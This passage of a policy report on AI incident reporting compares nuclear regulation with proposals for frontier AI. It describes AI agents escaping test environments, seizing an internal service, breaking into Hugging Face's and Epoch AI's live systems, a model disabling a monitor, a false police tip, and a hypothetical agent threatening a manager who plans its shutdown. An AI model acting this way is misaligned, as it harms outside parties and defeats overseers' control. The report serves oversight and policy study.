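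In an emergency, when there may be no time to ask permission, staff can depart from the licence but must report it within one hour. Of the events reported through non-emergency notices, only emergency departures from the technical specifications have a one-hour deadline. The NRC therefore requires faster notice of a deliberate departure than of an automatic shutdown. This is reasonable, since a plant outside its approved limits may be in a state that nobody has analysed. By contrast, an airline captain who breaks a flight rule in an emergency has ten days to explain it.

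### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The worst accident at an American nuclear power plant followed a very similar event that the regulator already knew about. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped. Because of a misleading gauge reading, the operators thought the reactor system had plenty of water and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power. After about 20 minutes the operators recognised the problem and closed a second valve to stop the leak, and the core was unharmed.

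On 28 March 1979, 18 months later, the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there also trusted the gauge and cut back the emergency cooling, but their reactor had been running at 97 per cent power. No one closed the second valve for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors, and the company and the NRC had each investigated the Davis-Besse event. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company, urged it to send operators clearer instructions on when to leave the emergency cooling running. He warned that the same sequence at full power could have damaged the fuel. An internal disagreement stalled the proposal, and the operators at Three Mile Island never received the instructions.

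The people who needed to analyse the event already knew about it, so a stricter duty to report would not have solved this problem. Nobody was clearly responsible for turning the analysis into instructions and making sure they reached every similar plant. In this respect the case resembles TWA Flight 514.

After the accident, the NRC set up an office to analyse operating experience, and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which plants share lessons and inspect each other. The NRC had learned of the accident more than three hours after it began, so it also changed how it receives urgent news. Its 1980 notice *Immediate Reporting of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors* describes a dedicated telephone line from each plant to an operations centre with a duty officer available at all hours.

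No American power reactor has suffered a core melt since 1979. No one can say how much of this record is due to reporting because, as in aviation, much else improved over the same period.

### How the NRC scores near misses

Reports are more useful if someone can identify the most dangerous events in them. The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, does this by estimating, mostly from the written reports, how close an event came to damaging a reactor core.

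The analysts start with a probabilistic risk model of the plant, which sets out the combinations of failures that could lead to core damage and assigns a probability to each failure. To assess an event, they treat it as certain and mark any equipment that failed as unavailable. They then calculate the probability that the remaining protections would also have failed. The result is the conditional probability of core damage, given the event.

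An event is a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. (The lower threshold can be higher for some shutdowns, so that routine trips do not count.)

Take an invented example in which a reactor has lost its normal cooling and has two barriers left against core damage. The first fails with probability 0.01 and the second with probability 0.02. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is:

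0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

This is two in ten thousand, which is 200 times the minimum for a precursor but only a fifth of the threshold for a significant one.

This result depends on the two barriers failing independently. Suppose there is also a probability of 0.001 that one shared cause, such as a flood, disables both. The total becomes 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0002, or about 0.0012, which makes the event a significant precursor. The shared cause contributes about five times as much to this total as the separate failures do. This helps explain why section 50.73 specifically requires a report when a single cause disables equipment in several safety systems, or in two independent parts of the same system.

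The programme can also score a lasting weakness that didn't cause an accident. Suppose a backup pump was broken for 73 days, a fifth of a year. The modelled chance of core damage is one in 100,000 per year with the pump working and four in 100,000 per year without it. The added risk is the difference, three in 100,000 per year, multiplied by 0.2 years, which is six in a million. The broken pump therefore counts as a precursor even though the plant never needed it.

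These scores allow the NRC to compare very different events, but a risk model cannot include failures that its developers did not think of. The programme also cannot score what a plant conceals, as Davis-Besse showed again in 2002. The NRC had wanted plants at high risk of cracking to inspect their reactor lids by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse wait until February 2002. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick. NRC analysts later estimated that this had added about six in a thousand to the probability of core damage, well above the threshold for a significant precursor. In 2006 the plant's operator paid $28 million and admitted that its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about the lid's condition and earlier inspections, on which the NRC had based its decision to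 extend the deadline.

### The international scale

Countries use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to tell the public how serious a nuclear event is. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Events with no safety significance are rated below the scale, at level 0. Three Mile Island was rated level 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were rated level 7. An event can reach level 3 if it weakens a plant's layers of protection, even if no radiation escapes.

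INES is designed for communication. For technical lessons, the same two agencies run the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, through which national authorities exchange detailed reports on events and their causes. Access is restricted, which lets countries share information they would not publish. A simple public rating and a separate, detailed confidential report could suit AI incidents too, if countries could agree on the rating levels.

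### What the nuclear rules depend on

Operators need a licence to run a commercial power reactor in the United States, and the NRC can attach conditions to that licence. An operator that hides an event puts its whole business at risk. The three American state laws on frontier AI do not require a licence to train or use a model, so a developer that fails to report an incident mainly risks a fine.

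The NRC also stations resident inspectors at the plants, so it does not rely only on what operators choose to tell it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires operators to give these inspectors office space and immediate access. An inspector who sees a shutdown in the morning will notice if there is no report by the evening. No frontier developer has a government inspector permanently on its premises with comparable rights.

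Even in nuclear power, this check is getting weaker. NRC staff proposed changes that would reduce annual inspection hours from 2,018 to 1,245, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. The NRC approved the overhaul in March 2026, as the society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* reports. The agency is also losing experienced people. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell as saying that "interns and fellows" will replace some of the agency's most senior staff. Fewer inspections will make the NRC rely more on operators' own reports, which will be harder to judge with fewer experts.

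Precursor scores require known failure rates, which nuclear engineers have collected over decades of tests on similar pumps, valves and generators. Nobody has comparable figures for AI safeguards. A filter that fails one in 100 ordinary tests might fail much more often against a determined attacker or a model searching for a way around it. Two filters trained on similar data may also miss the same requests, so multiplying their failure rates could make an event look much safer than it was.

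The United States also has fewer than 100 power reactors. Each trips less than once a year on average, so a call after every trip is little work. Nearly all of them belong to two basic types, so a lesson from one plant often applies to many others for decades. There are few frontier AI developers too, but they build different models, change them often and run safeguards that act far more frequently than a reactor's protection system.

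## Should near misses and events during testing be reported?

Most of the AI incidents that became public in 2026 happened while a company was training or testing a model, and no public account of them mentions an injury. A law that requires reports only after an injury would miss these events, and so would a law that exempts tests. The nuclear rules cover comparable events, but rules for a monthly generator test are easier to write because the generator is supposed to start. Researchers often test an AI model to see how badly it can behave, so bad behaviour may only mean that the test worked.

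### The case for earlier reports

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

A law could adopt either recommendation without the other. In California, the recommendation about testing would change little, because only the deception clause exempts any tests. If a developer lost control of a model during an evaluation and someone died, the developer would already have to report it. The recommendation would matter more in the EU, where the AI Act excludes research and testing on models before they reach the market.

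GovAI points out that although several jurisdictions already require reports, the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, hacked companies and government evaluators. Authorities keep most of the required reports confidential, so this is weaker evidence of bad laws than it seems. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, for example, but the public did not learn of the attack from that notice. California officials' view that the attack required no report is stronger evidence that the laws are inadequate.

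Near misses are useful mainly because they repeat. Hoefer argues that they can show what nearly fails again and again, while an accident shows what failed once. A large collection of near misses could also show which behaviours look alarming in an evaluation but rarely lead to harm. Developers should welcome this evidence against overreaction.

An early report might have been useful in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. If Anthropic had received a short notice in early June about the agents that OpenAI's staff saw reaching the internet in May, it might have searched its own records and found its first break-ins more than six weeks sooner. It might also have ignored the notice because nobody had been harmed.

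Some governments are now moving in GovAI's direction. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that on 28 October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a small international pilot, starting with an agreed set of incident categories. He noted that businesses and governments using AI models also encounter near misses, which existing rules may not cover. In California, Governor Newsom published recommendations on 18 November that include expanded incident reporting, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The announcement cites dozens of escapes from test environments but sets no new threshold. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, written with a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, asks more narrowly that California ensure the government receives enough information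 about serious incidents.

### Tests that are supposed to go wrong

The most serious objection is that a duty to report bad behaviour could make developers look for it less. A good evaluation team keeps rewriting its scenarios until the model lies, cheats or breaks out of a simulated environment. Suppose one developer runs 10,000 hard tests and gets 200 such results, while a competitor runs 100 easy tests and gets none. If developers must report every result, the first files 200 reports and looks reckless. Its managers may then become less willing to fund hard tests, which would leave everyone else knowing less about the next model.

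This is a good reason not to require a report of every bad result. It is a much weaker objection to a rule modelled on the nuclear exception for planned tests, which covers planned shutdowns but not accidental ones. An AI law could exempt outcomes that researchers designed the test to produce, and require a report when something leaves the test environment.

Researchers might build an imaginary company with its own email server to see whether an agent will threaten a manager who plans to shut it down. If the agent sends the threat to the imaginary manager, the test has worked as intended and no report is due. If the agent finds a working internet connection and writes to a real person, the developer should report it. The Hugging Face attack would clearly be reportable, because OpenAI wanted to measure how well its agents could attack computer systems but did not intend them to target Hugging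 Face's live systems.

SB 53's exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception depends only on the purpose of the test. If a model deceived its developer in such an evaluation and used that deception to escape onto the internet, the developer could argue that the exclusion still applied. A better exclusion would also require the behaviour to stay inside the test.

For this to work, the developer would have to write down the purpose and limits of each test beforehand. Otherwise, after any escape, it could claim that it had been testing whether the agent would escape. One page would often be enough to list the behaviour the researchers hope to provoke and the systems the agent may touch.

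Some results of planned tests deserve a report even if they stay in the laboratory. Nuclear operators must report a test that shows a whole safety system would have failed. The AI equivalent would be a test showing that the filter on a model already on sale lets through requests for help with a biological weapon. Although the researchers were looking for that weakness, customers may be able to exploit it until the developer fixes it. The same weakness in an unreleased prototype is less urgent because customers don't have access to the model.

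A harder case is a model that disables a monitor during a programming test. The model has not left the developer's network, but the researchers were not trying to provoke sabotage, and the monitor was a real safeguard rather than one staged for the test. The developer should treat this as an unplanned result.

Even with a careful exception, developers would have some reason to avoid risky tests. An agent with live internet access has more chances to cause a reportable event than one in a sealed network, so developers would run more tests in sealed networks. That is mostly good, because an open connection puts outsiders at risk. But a model may behave differently when its surroundings look artificial, so sealed tests could miss behaviour that appears in real use.

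Organisations other than developers also run tests. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an evaluation in October by a small firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents tried to break into the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, but they returned to the live site twice. The agents harmed nobody, and both organisations published accounts in November. The American state laws place the reporting duty on frontier developers, so they did not require either organisation to report.

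Neely says both sides were this open because each was certain the other would publish. That is plausible here, but a target can publish only if it notices what happened, and Anthropic's victims did not.

### Volume and early mistakes

The known incidents are far too few to bear out critics' other worry about broad reporting, that minor cases would bury the serious ones. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. The executive's own tally is over 80. Even the higher figure works out to about 240 a year, less than half the number of telephone reports that America's nuclear regulator expects.

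The number of reports would be much larger if every attempt had to be reported. If, for illustration, agents had tried to exceed a limit in 1 per cent of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, the review would have produced 1,410 reports. NASA receives more aviation safety reports than that in a typical week, but pilots write theirs without the legal review that a company's reports would probably go through.

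Developers could reduce the number of reports by filing one for each underlying cause. An attack by 700 agents would then produce one report, as would a faulty test environment that fails 40 times. The receiving agency would still have to decide which reports to read first. Ziosi and her co-authors include how to sort incident information among the choices that California must make early.

Another worry is that early reports can be wrong, as Anthropic's July account of its break-ins was. It may be unusually hard to establish what happened in an AI incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop in May found that an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident difficult to reproduce.

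This is a reason to ask for less in the first report. A developer can usually establish quickly what its agent did and which systems it touched, and it can explain why later. The nuclear rules and the EU's Code of Practice already work this way. American state law lacks the second step. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), it requires reports but doesn't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. The first deadline could also be longer for a near miss than for an attack in progress, because nobody is waiting for help.

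### What the federal guidance counts

The October guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA gives the most developed official definition of an event that need not harm anyone. It defines a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's limits or oversight. These limits can be "explicit or implicit", so a developer can't avoid the definition by leaving its rules unwritten. If a manager asks an agent to find a free meeting room and it cancels somebody else's meeting, it has arguably broken an implicit limit. The word "significant" presumably excludes cases this small, but the agencies do not define it. They leave common severity scores to future work and advise each organisation to set its own for now, so two companies could classify the same event differently.

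The definition applies during development, evaluation and use, and it covers cases where an agent operates machinery or contacts outsiders without permission. For a control near miss, the risk of a control incident must have been "reasonably foreseeable or imminent". "Imminent" is fairly strict, but "reasonably foreseeable" could cover a badly configured sandbox that no agent has yet tried to leave.

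An NSA press release describes control incidents more narrowly, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). A company that read only the press release might conclude that a breach inside its own network does not count. The guidance includes such breaches and is the better text to follow.

"Uninstructed", the most contentious word, means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. Suppose an attacker hides a message on a web page telling an agent to email a customer list to a stranger, and the agent obeys. The agencies treat this as an instructed action, so it is not the primary cause of a control incident. If the agent sends the same email without any such message, that action may well be the primary cause. The distinction is useful to engineers because the first agent was too easy to fool, while the second exceeded its task on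 its own.

The TechRadar piece calls the exclusion a blind spot. A victim whose customer list has been leaked is harmed whatever made the agent send it. The criticism is unfair to voluntary guidance on one kind of failure, since the email could still count as a cybersecurity incident under other rules. But it would be fair if a law copied the definition, because investigators may need weeks to find out whether an attacker was involved, and a developer could withhold its report in the meantime. A mandatory rule should require developers to report the event before its cause is known.

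The Trajectory Labs case shows a different difficulty, which is deciding whether the agents' actions were instructed. The firm told its agents never to give up, which could sound like an instruction to try anything. But it did not tell them to attack Epoch's website, so their actions were probably uninstructed.

National Law Review explains that, under the guidance, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target. Voluntary reports on control incidents and near misses go to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised. The Vanguard USA adds that developers should share details publicly as early as feasible, where appropriate.

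Because the channel is voluntary, it avoids most of the objections to a legal duty to report, but companies can leave out cases that embarrass them. The system is also unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice of 2 November, still lists incident information sharing and evidence collection as areas for future work. A National Law Review article nonetheless predicts that the definitions will shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and the documents that parties demand in lawsuits.

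### Four possible thresholds

A legislature that wants more reports than California now requires could set the threshold at any unauthorised effect outside the developer, at any breach of a control, or at any attempted breach. The table applies these thresholds and California's to three events of July 2026.

| Threshold | Hugging Face attack, 11–13 July | Agents take over an OpenAI internal service, 5 July | False tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July |
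|---|---|---|---|
| Injury or catastrophe | No | No | No |
| Any unauthorised effect outside the developer | Yes | No | Yes, although a spam filter caught it |
| Any breach of a control, even internal | Yes | Yes | Only if an implicit limit counts |
| Any attempt to breach a control | Yes | Yes | Only if an implicit limit counts |

A breach threshold can miss events that an outside-effect threshold would catch, such as the police tip. The test sent the model to live websites, so it was allowed to be on the page where it made its false statement. The model breached nothing unless the developer had a rule against submitting such forms or the law recognises implicit limits. A duty that covers breaches should therefore also cover unauthorised effects on outsiders.

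Requiring reports only for events that affect outsiders is the easiest threshold to defend to the public, because those people never agreed to take part in the test. But it would leave out many known events. The TechRadar piece estimates that only about half of the incidents reached an outside party.

The takeover on 5 July shows the value of including internal breaches. With New York's 72-hour deadline, a report would have been due on 8 July, the day OpenAI's agents reached the public internet and three days before they began breaking into Hugging Face. An agency would probably not have acted in time. But OpenAI would have had to explain in writing how its agents had taken over the service, and someone might then have questioned the decision to resume the evaluations on 7 July.

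Requiring developers to report every attempt is harder to justify. Agents that get stuck may try many things, most of which fail immediately, and the developers with the best monitoring would have the most to report. The most sensible rule would require individual reports of unauthorised outside effects and significant internal breaches, but only periodic counts of most failed attempts. An attempt that failed by luck should still count as a near miss, for example if a power cut stopped an agent that had gained access to a live payment system.

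### Why near misses have no score yet

A severity score would help an agency decide which near misses to read first. Nuclear precursor scores are not yet a usable model for one, because nobody knows how often AI safeguards fail. Nuclear analysts also score every event against one outcome, core damage, while an AI catastrophe could be anything from an engineered disease to an attack on a power grid.

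A developer that has kept the model and its test environment can restart an agent from the critical moment as often as it likes, whereas investigators cannot rerun a reactor accident. If 30 of 1,000 reruns end in a break-in, the estimated probability of a break-in from that moment is 3 per cent for that model in that environment.

This method is much less informative about rare disasters. If none of the 1,000 reruns ends badly, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the probability of a disaster is below about 0.3 per cent. To show that an event fell below the nuclear threshold of one in a million, the developer would need about three million reruns without a disaster. The developer also couldn't rerun the responses of a real company's security staff, and the results might not apply to the next model.

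For now, an agency could use rough categories based on whether the agent reached outside systems, how long the event went unnoticed, and whether a safeguard or luck stopped it. Better scores will need many comparable reports, so regulators have to start collecting reports before those scores exist.

### Reporting what the tests found

A government may also want the results of tests that went as planned. These results belong in regular reports on each model, since there may be no incident to report.

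The United States briefly required such reports. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold SB 53 later adopted. Developers had to give the federal government the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model fail or misbehave. Until NIST issued guidance on these tests, the reports were to include, in particular, results related to biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

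SB 53 revived part of the idea by requiring large developers to send California's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. AGORA lists the channel for these assessments alongside the one for incident reports. A summary could describe a dangerous ability months before a model's release, but the developer can leave out the underlying test results.

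LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that SB 53 does not require a company to report to the emergency office when it discovers a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The law relies instead on certain employees to come forward. The periodic summary may mention the danger, but possibly not for three months.

The EU's Code of Practice calls for more detail. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office a report covering its evaluations, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The report should include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can check the company's interpretation against some of what the model did. But developers do not have to submit a report for a model they never release, like the one behind most of the agents in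 the Hugging Face attack.

Important results can also come from outside the industry. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available AI models running on local computers could power a worm (a malicious program that spreads between devices) that could change its strategy as it spread. The university was not a frontier developer, so neither SB 53 nor the Code required a report.

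## Should it be reported when a safeguard is enforced?

Nuclear operators must report unplanned reactor shutdowns, but safeguards at a large AI company are triggered so often that a similar rule for every blocked chatbot request would overwhelm any agency. Whether a report is useful depends largely on who or what the company acted against. A closed account may point to a dangerous user, which is a matter for the police, while a halted training run may point to a dangerous model, which is a matter for an AI regulator. Most other enforcement is worth reporting only as a total number of cases.

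### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The German broadcaster DW reports that she killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI closed the account for breaking its rules, but did not refer it to the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Open AI sperrte Konto der Kanada-Verdächtigen acht Monate vor Amoklauf* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the user had described scenes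 of gun violence over several days. According to the same report, about a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police.

She got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. The company did not mention its concerns at a prearranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the attack, according to TVN24's *OpenAI nie powiadomiło policji. Teraz rząd szykuje kroki prawne*. A day later it asked to be put in touch with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force.

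Nobody can say whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. Israel National News reports that local police had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and temporarily removed firearms. A report might have added little, since the police already knew of her. But it might have been more useful than usual, because officers could have connected the conversations with the guns.

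Much of the evidence is still private. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, alleging that the company should have alerted the police, and families have filed more than 30 other suits. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give her details of the conversations, according to 24tv.ua's *Канадська провінція подає до суду на OpenAI, вважаючи, що ChatGPT допоміг убивці*. In October, OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

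OpenAI now says it would refer the same account to the police. Its April 2026 policy, *Our commitment to community safety*, still requires an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, but reviewers can find such a risk even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a time. The wording of the threshold has hardly changed, but the company says it applies it more broadly, and outsiders cannot check how much more broadly. O'Leary dates some of the changes to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI may have relaxed its criteria before the attack without reviewing the accounts it had already closed.

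### A duty to warn

Therapists in California already have a duty of this kind. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. An AI company that closes a user's account over alarming messages also has information that potential victims lack. Closing the account may even increase the danger if the company tells nobody, because the user can carry on elsewhere and the company can no longer see what they write.

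But a therapist has met the patient, while an AI company usually has only text from a stranger, who may be a novelist, a frightened teenager or someone briefly enraged. OpenAI told CityNews that it avoids referring too many people because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026). A visit from armed officers can also endanger a person in a mental health crisis.

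People who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop telling it about violent thoughts, including people it would have steered towards help. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might refer threats to the police, Al-Sibai reported in the magazine Futurism that many users were furious. A legal duty to report would add another danger, because a government could extend it to political speech, as China's rules already do.

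### A million false alarms

Dangerous users are so rare that even a very good detector will mostly flag harmless people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has a billion users and that one in a million is planning serious violence. That makes 1,000 dangerous users. A detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

- dangerous users flagged: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900
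- harmless users flagged: 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct, so if the company sent every flag to the police, officers would spend nearly all their time on people who had done nothing wrong.

Human review is supposed to fix this. At ten minutes per flag, a million flags would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 100 full-time reviewers for a year. A company with a billion users can afford that, but accuracy is a bigger problem. The table shows how the result depends on how many harmless users the reviewers pass on by mistake, assuming they recognise 720 (80 per cent) of the dangerous users among the flags.

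| Harmless flags passed on by reviewers | Reports to police | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| All (no review) | About 1,001,000 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 10,720 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 42% |
| 0.01% | 820 | 88% |

Reviewers would have to reject 999 of every 1,000 harmless flags for even 42 per cent of reports to be correct, and these flags are the harmless conversations that the detector rated most alarming. Probably no one can do this from text alone. Even if reviewers could, the system would miss 280 of the 1,000 dangerous users, 100 at the first stage and 180 at the second. It would also miss anyone who never mentioned their plans to the chatbot, and this example doesn't count those people.

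How accurate a report must be depends on what the police do with it. If one report in 15 is correct, a report is a poor reason to send armed officers to someone's door, but it may justify a five-minute check of existing records. In Tumbler Ridge, such a check could have turned up the earlier visits and the removed firearms. The police can therefore add information the company lacks, as long as the company sends few enough reports for someone to read them.

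These numbers also show why closing an account is a bad trigger for a report. Companies close accounts for many reasons, including spam and fraud, and most closures are not evidence of violence. A duty to report every closure would also give companies a reason to leave doubtful accounts open. The trigger should be the danger that reviewers see in the conversation, whether or not the account is closed.

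### Canada's Bill C-34

In June, the Canadian government introduced a digital safety bill, House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). It would create a Digital Safety Commission, which would have to issue guidelines on when a chatbot operator "should notify" the RCMP, but it would not oblige operators to call the police. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. Unlike OpenAI's threshold, this wording does not require the danger to be imminent. Read literally, it could cover a large share of the false alarms in the example above, so the guidelines would need to be much more precise than the bill.

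Operators would also have to send the Commission a safety plan with their criteria for notifying the police, the number of notifications, and the circumstances of each. The published version would leave out the circumstances, which is sensible because the public can judge the criteria without reading about individual users. Bruno (2026) points out in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* that a rule to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, but that nobody outside a company can examine a threshold it keeps secret.

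The plan covers only cases that an operator referred to the police, so it would have missed the account closed in June 2025, which OpenAI decided not to refer. The Commission would learn more from the number of accounts closed over violence without a referral, and from reading a random sample of them. Regulations under the bill could add both requirements to the plan.

Canada's Bill C-34 does not require operators to search for harmful content. But if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people, so it would need to recognise such statements. The Department of Justice Canada's legal statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression, liberty and protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill affects.

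None of this will happen soon. A parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses on 19 November, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital* (2026). CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots, spurred by school shooting, faces* reported in June that officials expected the bill to take about a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, so the regulator would be in place around the end of 2028. Sharma also wants changes to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, but Robert Diab, a law professor, said in CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) that existing offences and the bill would be enough.

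### Reports of child sexual abuse material

US federal law already requires online platforms to report some of what they detect about users. A provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house that passes reports to the police. As in the Canadian bill, providers do not have to search for the material, but they face fines if they knowingly fail to report what they find.

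NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. The number fell partly because of a change that lets platforms combine reports about the same viral image. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed platforms, NCMEC staff and police about the system for a 2024 Stanford Internet Observatory report. They found that officers struggled to tell which reports would lead to a child in danger, because a report about an old image shared as a sick joke can look the same as one about an abuser with access to a child. Many reports lacked basic information about the user or the offence. Some platforms did not state whether an employee had looked at the file, and without that information, investigators may need a warrant to open it.

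AI companies have already added to the problem. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had sent most of the more than one million AI-related reports that NCMEC received in 2025, after finding the material in data it had collected for training models. A NCMEC official said the reports were of no practical use because Amazon had not said where the material came from. Amazon said it had deliberately set a low detection threshold to avoid missing anything. This is a natural choice, since companies can be fined for failing to report but not for sending useless reports.

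A duty to report threats of violence would probably work worse than the duty to report child abuse images. Those images are illegal in themselves, and software can match many of them against a database of known files. A conversation about a shooting is usually legal, and whether it is a threat depends on what the user intends. Judging by the NCMEC system, a law on threats should require each report to include a statement that a person has read the conversation, the reason for concern, and enough information to locate the user. The law should also protect a company that decides in good faith not to report, since a company that fears punishment only for failing to report will report everything.

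### Counts of crisis referrals and misuse

Where reports of individual cases would be useless or intrusive, a law can require totals instead. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots (systems designed to maintain a human-like relationship with a user), requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service, along with their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports cannot contain personal information, and the office will publish the data.

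These counts will show whether an operator's safeguard is running. A popular companion app that reports no referrals in a year almost certainly has a broken detector or has not switched it on. The counts will also show how often chatbots refer users to crisis lines, which may need more staff. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week.

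A rise in the count is much harder to interpret. If an app's referrals go from 100,000 to 150,000, a larger share of its users may be in distress, or it may just have 50% more users. The operator may also have made its detector more sensitive, which could mean it now catches people it used to miss or refers people who don't need help. A fall is just as hard to interpret. SB 243 limits the report to the items it lists, which do not include the number of users or conversations, so the office won't be able to calculate a referral rate from the reports alone.

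OpenAI's reports to NCMEC have the same weakness. They rose 69 per cent, from about 75,000 in the first half of 2025 to 126,597 a year later. OpenAI explains in its notes for 2025 that several reports can concern the same user or file, and that follow-up reports count too. The increase could therefore come from more abuse, more users, better detection or more reports per case.

To interpret such counts, a regulator would need the number of users, a record of any changes to the detector, and expert review of two random samples of conversations. A sample of those that led to a referral would show how many were false alarms. A sample of the rest would give some idea of what the detector had missed, but it would have to be large because such cases are rare.

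AI developers also publish accounts of misuse without being legally required to. In February 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). In one case, described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI inferred from these reports that there was a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent, which a count of blocked requests could not have revealed.

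The company chooses which cases to publish, though, and it has an incentive to choose those in which its safeguards worked. The published cases are therefore good evidence of what some attackers attempt, but not of how often they succeed. A law could require companies to report each year how many accounts they closed for each serious kind of misuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons, and leave detailed case reports voluntary. Readers could then at least see how many cases the published ones were drawn from.

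### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their work after the incidents that came to light from July. Halting this work was also enforcement, but against the companies' own models and projects.

| Company | What stopped | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal work on its unreleased Astra model that did not meet strengthened controls | OpenAI statement, 7 August |
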